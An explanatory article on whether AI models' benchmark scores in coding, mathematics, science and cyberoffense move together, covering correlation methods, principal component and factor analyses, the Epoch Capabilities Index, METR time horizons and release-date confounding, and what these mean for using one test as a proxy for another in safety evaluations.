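# How AI capabilities relate to one another, and whether testing one predicts another

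## What it means for one capability to predict another

Developers, governments and outside researchers test AI models on separate skills, such as programming, mathematics, scientific knowledge or finding security flaws in software. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare models. Nobody runs every benchmark on every model, so people often judge a skill they have not tested from one they have. A test used this way is called a proxy, and its reliability depends on how closely the tested and untested skills rise and fall together.

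Suppose a company has trained a model that solves more programming tasks than any of its earlier models, but has not yet tested how well the model attacks computer systems or how much of an AI researcher's work it could do. What can the company conclude about either from the programming result? The answer matters because developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*).

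### The main tests

Much of the evidence comes from a handful of measures.

- *SWE-bench* (2023) tests programming with 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects, which a model must resolve by editing the project's code.
- GPQA tests science with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with or near a doctorate in the field get 65% right, and skilled outsiders with web access 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Developers usually report the 198 hardest questions, known as GPQA Diamond.
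- FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* places them in tiers that run from undergraduate level to research level.
- CyberGym tests one part of cyberoffense. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model receives a description of the flaw and the unrepaired code, and must write an input that crashes the old version and leaves the repaired one running.
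- The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, expresses a model's ability as a length of task.

The time horizon needs more explanation, because it is not a percentage of correct answers. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first times people with the relevant expertise on each task. It then has the model try each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fits a curve of success against task length:

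$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, $\alpha$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means the model has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may need far less time. The tasks cover software, machine learning and some security work, and METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks.

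### Capability, score and permitted behaviour

A capability is what a model can do on a class of tasks when someone prompts it properly and gives it suitable tools. Nobody can observe a capability directly. The design guide *ECBD* (2024) describes a benchmark as a way to gather evidence about it, and that evidence depends on the test conditions. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at length before acting, its success rate on CyberGym rose from 7.7% to 22.0%, but the same change helped Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly. A comparison of the two models' cyber skill in a single setting would therefore partly reflect the setting.

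Scores also change for reasons unrelated to the models. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Near the top of a benchmark's range, differences in score can stop separating models of different capability, which *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls saturation.

What a score predicts also depends on what the test measures. CyberGym's main task asks a model to reproduce a flaw that someone has already found and described. Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), built from 920 vulnerabilities, also asks the model to discover the flaw and repair it. A high score on the original is therefore good evidence that a model can reproduce flaws, but weaker evidence about "cyberoffense". Benchmark labels can also be misleading. *What AI Benchmarks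 Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranks models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do. BBQ's questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss that through prejudice or bad reasoning.

What a model does for an ordinary user can differ from what it is able to do, because safeguards (refusal training and filters) block a use without removing the ability behind it. A model that refuses to write attack code may score near zero on a cyber test and still be able to write the code. If a developer puts a strict cyber filter on a model that programs well, comparing its programming and cyber scores will wrongly suggest that it has the first skill but not the second. A fair study of how capabilities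 relate has to measure both without the safeguards.

### Association, prediction and causation

"Coding skill predicts cyber skill" may mean three things. It may describe an association, where models that are better at coding tend to be better at cyberattack. It may be a claim about prediction, that one can estimate a new model's cyber score from its coding score closely enough to act on. Or it may be a causal claim, that training which raises coding skill also raises cyber skill, and that removing one damages the other. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

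To support a claim that scores on two tests are associated, a researcher needs the scores of many models on both tests and a measure of how closely the two sets of scores agree. The example below uses five invented models.

| Model | Coding score (%) | Cyber score (%) | Coding rank | Cyber rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 40 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 50 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
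| E | 60 | 48 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's correlation measures how near the points lie to a straight line. For each model, take the distance of its coding score $x$ from the coding average $\bar{x}$ and of its cyber score $y$ from the cyber average $\bar{y}$, multiply the two, and add up the products. Then divide by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

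The averages are 40 and 14. The products are 240, 80, 0, −40 and 680, which sum to 960, with Model E contributing 680 of that. The squared distances sum to 1,000 and 1,480, so $r = 960/\sqrt{1{,}480{,}000}$, or about 0.79.

Rank correlation, or Spearman's measure, ignores the sizes and asks only whether the two tests put the models in the same order. With $d$ the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ the number of models, and no ties,

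$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Only B and C swap ranks, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.90$. If E had scored 90 on the cyber test instead of 48, Spearman's $\rho$ would still be 0.90.

Epoch AI uses rank correlation for its own comparisons because it ignores the size of the differences between scores. Progress on benchmarks is uneven and flattens out near the top, so two tests can rank models identically even when their scores don't fall on a straight line. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores support claims about order far better than claims about amount. Someone who gets six out of ten questions right on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would say they are 50% better. The essay applies the same reasoning to time horizons, citing 293 minutes for Claude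 Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability in equal steps, that one version change would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

But the order of models' scores gives little basis for predicting the scores themselves, as the toy table shows. Suppose we hide model E's cyber score and estimate it from the other four models, whose coding and cyber scores have a rank correlation of 0.80. The best straight line through those four rises 0.22 cyber points for each coding point, so it predicts a cyber score of 11 for E, which scored 60 on coding. E's actual cyber score is 48. The line correctly ranks E first but underestimates its score by 37 points. Predictive claims need this kind of test, called held-out prediction, in which a researcher hides known scores, estimates them and compares the estimates with the true values. The example is contrived, but safety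 teams should worry about cases like it, where a new model falls outside the range of all the earlier ones.

In real scores, too, finding one dominant factor doesn't settle how best to predict a missing score. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard as of July 2026, including four "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. By a rule he had fixed in advance, the economic scores did not form a group of their own, and the only factor that passed was a general one, a single statistical dimension running through all twelve benchmarks. But when Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn, a three-factor summary of the other eleven predicted it somewhat better than their plain average did, accounting for 81% of the variation against 77%. The gain is small, and it reversed under one family of statistical methods, though those methods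 fitted worse overall.

Neither exercise shows what would happen if a developer changed a model. Suppose the developer of model C trains it on more programming problems until its coding score reaches 60. Model E in the table has a coding score of 60 and a cyber score of 48, but its cyber score may come from its size or from security material in its training data. C has gained neither, so its cyber score may not reach 48. As Zhu says of his own data, release date is a proxy for everything that changes in newer models, and a leaderboard cannot separate those factors.

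In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to do well on SWE-bench. None of them succeeded on more than 2.0% of the CyberGym tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, succeeded on 17.9%. This suggests that specialised coding training did little to prepare these models for security work, but the models compared may differ in much besides that training. Testing whether the training itself affects security performance would require the same model's cyber score before and after it, and ideally the score of an identical model given an equal amount of some other training.

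### Deep and contingent worlds

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025), Greg Burnham offered two possible explanations for why so many scores rise together. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. All a developer can do is raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

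AI has produced examples that look like each. AlphaGo played go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores will be highly correlated across finished models whether the link between capabilities is deep or contingent. If it is deep, a newer model has more of a single underlying ability, so it scores higher than older models on every benchmark. If it is contingent, a newer model still scores higher on every benchmark, because its developer has bought better data for programming, mathematics and whatever else customers ask for. Adding more benchmarks of the familiar kind therefore won't help much in telling the two apart. The results would differ only where a developer stops paying to improve one skill, or pays to improve only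 one.

Burnham sees a little evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's Claude models, which are better at computer-based work and worse at advanced mathematics than their overall level would suggest, a pattern that fits the company's priorities. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training material might be stronger evidence, although such training could also improve performance on other tasks. He proposes finding a benchmark of something unusual that no model has been trained on, and checking whether scores on it still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what counts as unusual.

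The answer matters because developers already use proxies in some safety decisions. If the deep picture is right, a strong coding score is a warning sign of cyberattack ability even when nobody trained the model for it, and developers cannot remove the dangerous skill and keep the rest. Protection then has to come from safeguards and access controls. If the contingent picture is closer to the truth, a developer could leave attack skills out of a model. A developer could also add them through specialised training that barely changes a general index, and a proxy that had worked on every earlier model would then give false reassurance. The truth is probably somewhere in between and varies across pairs of skills, which is why the training experiments are more informative than another correlation table would be.

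The difference also matters for the cost of testing. Wang and colleagues spent over $40,000 on access to commercial models, plus 1,000 hours of high-end processor time, to test eleven models on one cyber benchmark. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 such hours for their 56 models, and they limited the hours by leaving out every task that takes more than one exchange with the model, which excludes most of what makes cyberattack or research hard. METR also has to pay for human working time, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some new models late and skip others because it lacks capacity. A proxy that held in the deep sense would save most of this expense, but with a contingent one, someone would have to run the expensive test again whenever developers changed what they train for.

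## How closely benchmark scores move together across models

Studies of association start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most summarize it with two numbers: the typical correlation between pairs of benchmarks, and the share of the total variation that a single dimension accounts for. These numbers are less independent than they look, as a little algebra shows.

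### From scores to components

Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how widely their scores spread, so analysts usually put the scores on a common scale first. They subtract the benchmark's average from each score and divide the result by the standard deviation, which is the typical distance from that average. Each benchmark's scores then have an average of 0 and a variance (the squared standard deviation) of 1.

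Next they correlate each benchmark's column of scores with every other column. Fifteen benchmarks make 105 pairs. The results go in a square grid called the correlation matrix, which has 1s down the diagonal because each benchmark correlates perfectly with itself.

Principal component analysis condenses this grid. It gives each of the $K$ benchmarks a weight $w_i$, adds up each model's weighted scores, and picks the weights that make the total vary as much as possible from model to model. The squared weights must sum to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always win. If $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between benchmarks $i$ and $j$, the variance of the total is

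$$\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j r_{ij}$$

The first principal component is the total with the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among totals uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variances of all $K$ components add up to $K$, so a component's share of the variation is its variance divided by $K$.

Suppose now that every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$. No test deserves more weight than another, so each gets $1/\sqrt{K}$. The double sum then has $K$ diagonal terms worth $1/K$ each and $K(K-1)$ other terms worth $r/K$ each. They add up to $1+(K-1)r$, and the first component's share is

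$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

For five tests that all correlate at 0.73, this share is 3.92/5, or 78%, compared with 20% for five unrelated tests. As the number of tests grows, the share falls towards $r$ itself, and with fifteen tests at 0.73 it is 75%. So a claim that one dimension explains three quarters of benchmark variation may only restate a typical correlation of about 0.73. When the correlations are unequal, applying the formula to their average gives the minimum share, because weighting the tests equally produces that share and the best weights produce one at least as large.

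### Correlations between pairs of benchmarks

Epoch AI computed rank correlations between benchmarks on its public results hub, using only a set in which every pair shared at least five models. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

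Epoch AI's page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and one passage swaps the correlations within and across categories. The figures here come from Epoch AI's shorter write-up of the same study, which has 15 benchmarks and a higher correlation within categories than across them.

The gap between a correlation of 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories matters for prediction, although Epoch AI describes the second as nearly as high as the first. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one set of scores that a linear fit to the other explains, which is 62% for 0.79 and 46% for 0.68. These percentages are only a rough guide because the rule applies to Pearson correlations, and these are rank correlations. Measured by standard deviation, knowing a model's score on one test reduces the uncertainty about its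 score on another by about 39% if the tests share a category and about 27% if they don't, so most of the uncertainty remains in both cases.

Individual cells of the matrix are unreliable. With only five shared models, Spearman's $\rho$ moves in steps of 0.1, and two unrelated tests would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. A median over 105 pairs is much steadier, but it is biased upward because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

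### What remains after the first component

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a component analysis on the scores behind the organisation's general index. He included only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For models tested at several reasoning settings, he used the best result.

The table still had many gaps, and component analysis needs a complete table. Burnham filled each gap with an average of the scores from the five most similar models, weighted by similarity. Before filling the gaps, he converted the scores with the logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is nearly twice as large as one from 50% to 60%. The estimated scores assume that similar models score similarly, so some of the pattern in the completed table comes from the method used to fill it.

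The first component accounted for about half the variance. The twelve benchmarks that contribute most to it all had positive and fairly even weights, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath's hardest tier. A model's score on this component is therefore close to a simple average across tests, which is why Burnham interprets it as general capability.

Half is well below the 75% that a uniform correlation of 0.73 would produce, and for a few dozen benchmarks it corresponds to an average correlation nearer 0.5. The two Epoch AI analyses used different selections of benchmarks and different measures of agreement, and the pairwise study kept only benchmarks with enough models in common. These differences are probably enough to explain the gap, but they also mean that 0.73 is more representative of benchmarks run on many models than of benchmarks in general.

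Burnham used parallel analysis to judge which of the remaining components were real. This method keeps a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component extracted from random tables of the same shape. The second component was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

The second component has positive weights on tests where a model acts over many steps: The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work; OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35), which involve operating a computer; and the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). It has negative weights on the video test VideoMME (−0.35), the visual physics test VPCT (−0.28) and FrontierMath's hardest tier (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, and GPT-5 scored lowest of all.

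FrontierMath's hardest tier counts positively in the first component and negatively in the second. The second component describes a model's strengths and weaknesses relative to its overall level, so a model that scores high on it may still beat every older model at mathematics.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number for its general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model $m$ takes a score on benchmark $b$ of

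$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise from there: at a slope of 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73% and one half a unit below scores 27%.

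Only the scores are observed, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method works without the rest because two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both, much as two chess players can have comparable ratings without having met.

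The formula alone does not fix a scale. Its predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you multiply them all by a number and divide the slopes by that number. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model and refits everything as data arrive, so a model's index can change even if nobody retests it.

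Across the benchmarks in its pairwise study, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the index and each benchmark, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. The agreement is partly circular because these benchmarks are inputs to the index. It also follows largely from the pairwise correlations. If fifteen tests all correlate with one another at 0.73, their average correlates with each of them at the square root of the first component's share, which is about 0.86. The average tracks each test better than the tests track one another because averaging reduces the effect of differences specific to individual tests. The low of 0.46 is arguably more useful to know, since it shows that a benchmark can be part of the index and still rank models quite differently from it.

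Ho and colleagues also checked the fit by comparing the scores their formula predicts with the real ones. The average $R^2$, the share of variation in scores that the predictions account for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These too were scores used to fit the formula. Some of the misses were systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Burnham's second component shows a similar contrast, but both analyses draw on Epoch AI's collection of scores, so the findings are not independent.

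A harder test is to compare the index with a measure on a different scale. Ho and colleagues took models with a METR time horizon, used about 60% of them to fit a straight line from the index to the logarithm of the horizon, and held back the rest for validation. The $R^2$ was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative $R^2$, which means its predictions were worse than predicting the average horizon for every model. This is surprising because METR's tasks are mostly software work. The samples for single benchmarks were small, so the result may be a fluke, but it is a reason not to choose a single benchmark as a proxy just because its subject seems relevant.

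The index cannot show that capability has a single dimension, because it is built on the assumption that it does. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false, and that they made it to see how well the simplest model would work. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI while being very capable in its own field, and it now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the ECI can combine many benchmarks because, unlike time horizons, it doesn't tie capability to an outside quantity such as hours of human work, but that this makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

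### Earlier studies: three factors, one factor, eight

The first researchers to study this borrowed factor analysis from psychology, where Charles Spearman had used it to argue for general intelligence. It resembles component analysis but makes a stronger assumption. Each benchmark score is a mixture of a few hidden abilities plus something peculiar to that benchmark:

$$x_b = \lambda_{b1}f_1 + \lambda_{b2}f_2 + \dots + e_b$$

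The $f$s are the hidden factors, and each loading $\lambda$ measures how strongly a benchmark depends on a factor. The term $e_b$ covers everything the benchmark doesn't share with the others, including noise. Component analysis tries to account for all the variation, without separating what the benchmarks share from what they don't.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied this to 29 models from the GPT-3 era and 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They concluded that capability was "not monolithic" and described three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance.

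Their results linked instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, to better reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). Larger models did better on all three factors. The bias test BBQ loaded almost entirely on the reasoning factor. Years later, Desai and colleagues noticed the same thing in a newer set of models.

But 29 models are very few for estimating this many loadings, and the fit was poor. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on a standard fit index, where 0.90 is the usual threshold for acceptable. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and got nearly the same three groups of tasks. This makes the grouping more credible, but it can't make up for the small number of models.

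A year later, Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded results for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591 for their main analysis. The correlations among their twelve tests were all positive, averaging 0.73 and ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. Human cognitive tests typically correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50.

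The researchers had expected four abilities under a general one, following a standard theory of human intelligence, but that model failed because it gave some of the factors negative variances, which is impossible. A model with a general factor running through all twelve tests, plus a weaker one shared by the knowledge and reading tests, did fit. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, which later papers quote as 66%. Some quote 85% instead, but that is not the journal article's result for these 591 models, so the two figures should not be treated as estimates of the same thing.

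The tests were also fairly similar. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac say that the narrow selection may have inflated the general factor.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead reported eight factors in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks themselves, with three prompts per task, so they had scores for every model on every task. Tasks with similar formats often loaded most on different factors. MNLI and QNLI both test whether a model can tell what follows from a piece of text, but MNLI loaded most on a factor for everyday language understanding and QNLI on one for finer-grained inference. The eight factors stayed nearly the same when they removed any one task, and reappeared when they left out a random 30% of the models.

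Some of the eight factors are more solid than others. The factor labelled "General NLU", for everyday language understanding, has nine tasks with loadings of 0.78 or more, while the one for social and ethical judgement has no positive loading above 0.38.

### Why the number of factors differs

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 short reasoning tasks from the public leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac had used. Parallel analysis suggested five factors.

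| Analysis | Models | Tests | Rule for the number of dimensions | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity (Hull method) | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then changes to improve fit | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| Epoch AI (Burnham) | Those with 8 or more scores | Those from 2023 on | Parallel analysis | 1, and 1 borderline |
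| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Variance above 1, and 85% of variance covered | 8 |
| Kearns | Public leaderboard | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules in the fourth column. If five mathematics tests and five coding tests correlated at Epoch AI's two medians, 0.79 within a subject and 0.68 across subjects, the first component would explain 75.6% of the variation. The second, which contrasts mathematics with coding, would explain 7.6%, and the other eight would explain 2.1% each.

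These tests were constructed to fall into two groups, but the usual rules for choosing the number of components give one or three. Kaiser's rule keeps components with a variance above 1, and it gives one because the second component's variance is 0.76. Parallel analysis also gives one, because random data nearly always produce a second component with a larger variance than that. A rule that adds components until they cover 85% of the variance gives three. A strong general dimension makes smaller but real differences easy to miss.

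Kaiser's rule can also keep too many components when the table has almost as many tests as models. In a table of random numbers for 60 models and 44 tests, more than a dozen components would typically pass. Maimon and colleagues applied the rule to a table of that size. Their stability checks make it unlikely that the eight factors are pure noise, but the team describes eight as a practical level of detail for their tasks and does not claim it is the one correct number.

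The percentages also depend on how the analyst divides up shared variation. Principal component analysis assigns as much of it as possible to the first dimension. Burnell and colleagues instead rotated their three factors, re-expressing the same summary so that each task would load mainly on one factor, and let the factors correlate, which spreads the shared variation over all three. Their largest factor held 33% of the variance, but the average correlation of 0.56 across their 27 tasks implies that a first principal component would have held at least 58%. Similarly, Ilić and Gignac's general factor held 65.6%, but the average correlation of 0.73 across their twelve tests implies a first component of at least 75%. The same scores can therefore be fairly described as having either three factors or one dominant dimension.

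The factors found also depend on the scale of the scores. When Kearns analysed raw percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and the next for 16%. When he converted the same percentages with the logit and fitted the same kind of model, he found two factors of similar size, accounting for 41% and 37%, and a third accounting for 14%. His thesis attributes much of the dominant factor in the raw scores to model size, and controlling for size lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. But changing the scale was enough to split that factor, even without controlling for size.

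The strength of the general dimension also depends on which models are sampled. A sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones will show a strong general dimension, because the large models beat the small ones at nearly everything. Ilić and Gignac's sample ran from about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to well over 80 billion. The open models in Maimon and colleagues' sample had between 2 and 27 billion, a narrower range that makes it easier to see differences in what each model is good at.

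Finally, an ability can appear as a factor only if the table contains tests of it, preferably several. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because HELM includes tests that measure next-word prediction directly, whereas Ilić and Gignac had no such tests. None of Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks involved writing programs or breaking into computer systems, so their three factors cannot show whether those skills belong together. Epoch AI's cyber index uses many benchmarks that the general ECI leaves out, so the ECI reflects only part of the available evidence on cyber skill.

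## Why scores correlate, and when the correlation misleads

Two tests can rank models alike for several different reasons, and some of those reasons stop applying once developers change how they train. There are at least five candidates:

- A single mechanism inside the models does much of the work on both tests, so whatever improves it raises both scores.
- A developer with a larger or cleaner collection of text gets more mathematics, code and science along with it, and the model improves at all of them.
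- Some models had more compute (calculation spent on training), which helps with almost everything.
- Developers worked on many skills separately over the same years, as in the contingent world.
- The tests resemble each other in content or format, so they partly measure the same thing twice.

Psychologists have debated why test scores correlate for more than a century. In response to Spearman's case for general intelligence, Godfrey Thomson argued that tests could correlate positively just because they draw on some of the same skills. If people have many small, unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 70% of them, then about 70% of the skills used in one test are also used in any other. Scores on the two tests would correlate at about 0.7, even without a general ability.

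In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies this dispute to AI. Both sides accept the first principal component as a summary of the correlations, but they disagree about whether it reflects an underlying cause. Spearman's account resembles the deep world, while Thomson's resembles the contingent world in needing no single underlying ability.

### Release date as a common cause

Take two skills that share nothing except that developers improve both over time. Each model's scores are

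$$A = D + a, \qquad B = D + b$$

where $D$ is the part that depends on release date, and $a$ and $b$ are independent of it and of each other. If $D$ has a variance of 4 across the sample and $a$ and $b$ each have a variance of 1, the correlation is

$$\frac{\text{var}(D)}{\text{var}(D)+1}=\frac{4}{5}=0.8$$

If the sample includes only models released close together, so that the variance of $D$ falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. When releases are evenly spaced and scores climb steadily, this variance grows with the square of the period covered, so cutting a four-year sample to one year lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.2.

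Estimates of $B$ from $A$ are more accurate in the narrow sample, with a typical error of 1.10 compared with 1.34 in the wide sample, but test $A$ helps much less. Guessing the average $B$ score every time would give errors of 1.12 in the narrow sample and 2.24 in the wide one, so using test $A$ reduces the error by about 2% in the narrow sample and 40% in the wide one. Someone who knew the effect of release date would have an error of 1.00 in both samples without running test $A$.

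In Epoch AI's example, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), while Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Scores on Fiction.liveBench can therefore diverge more easily from scores on other tests. The difference in how well the two benchmarks correlate with other tests may come from the models they cover rather than the skills they test.

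An analyst can check for this by fitting each benchmark's scores to release date and correlating the residuals. No correlation would remain in the invented example, but a good deal remains in real data.

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, but fewer than half of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. Nineteen models had scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (writing short programs) and GPQA Diamond. Among these models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each test. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from every test, the first component still accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.71. Judging from the 90% share, the average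 before the adjustment was about 0.87, so most of the association remained after it.

Zhu made a similar adjustment on his leaderboard of recent models, using the 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Release date explained about half the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so there may have been no real drop. Some entries were the same model at different reasoning settings. With one entry per model, 89 entries remained and the drop was 24.1 points.

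Zhu also controlled for training compute in the 58 models where he knew it. Controlling for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, and controlling for both date and compute lowered it by 9.3. He thinks the two overlap because later models are also larger. Still, it is odd that adding compute made the drop smaller, and I would put little weight on this measure in such a small sample.

These adjustments can remove too much of the correlation or too little. If one shared mechanism has been improving year by year, subtracting the time trend also removes much of the evidence for it. But developers often release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one usually scores higher on every test. Adjusting for date does not remove that difference.

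### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer also split the models by period, which limits the effect of date without assuming a straight-line trend. He used four tests for this analysis, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
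| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He interprets the fall from 92% as specialisation. In 2023 every laboratory took much the same approach, using larger models and more data. Their approaches later diverged, and some laboratories built models that reason at length before answering.

The 64% is weak evidence for this argument because it comes from only four models. Four models taking four unrelated tests would typically produce a first component of about 60%, because so few data points always line up to some extent by chance. Krakauer also says he cannot confirm the second factor that seems to appear in that period.

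The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is better supported. Krakauer argues that date cannot explain it because models within a period appeared only months apart, but the 2023 period lasted thirteen months and the next lasted six, and a longer window produces higher correlations. Some of the tests were also nearing their ceilings by 2024. For any single pair of tests, samples of eight and seven models could easily give correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 by chance. Models may well have specialised, but this table is weak evidence for it.

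The same caution applies to the paper's correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Krakauer suggests that coding ability and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. Yet HumanEval correlated strongly with the original MMLU across a wider range of models. MMLU-Pro is recent, so the models with scores on it are too, and many models were already close to full marks on HumanEval by then. Nine models had scores on all six of his main tests, and with that few, a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.69.

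Most of the apparent trade-off between skills in Krakauer's results is not a real one. When he removed the first component from the five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, gains in one skill come at the expense of another.

But the five tests had almost equal weights in that component, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's own average from its five standardized scores. The five remainders then add up to zero, and they cannot all rise together. For $K$ tests with equal spread, their average correlation has to be

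$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

which for five tests is −0.25. The negative average would appear even if no skill ever cost a model another.

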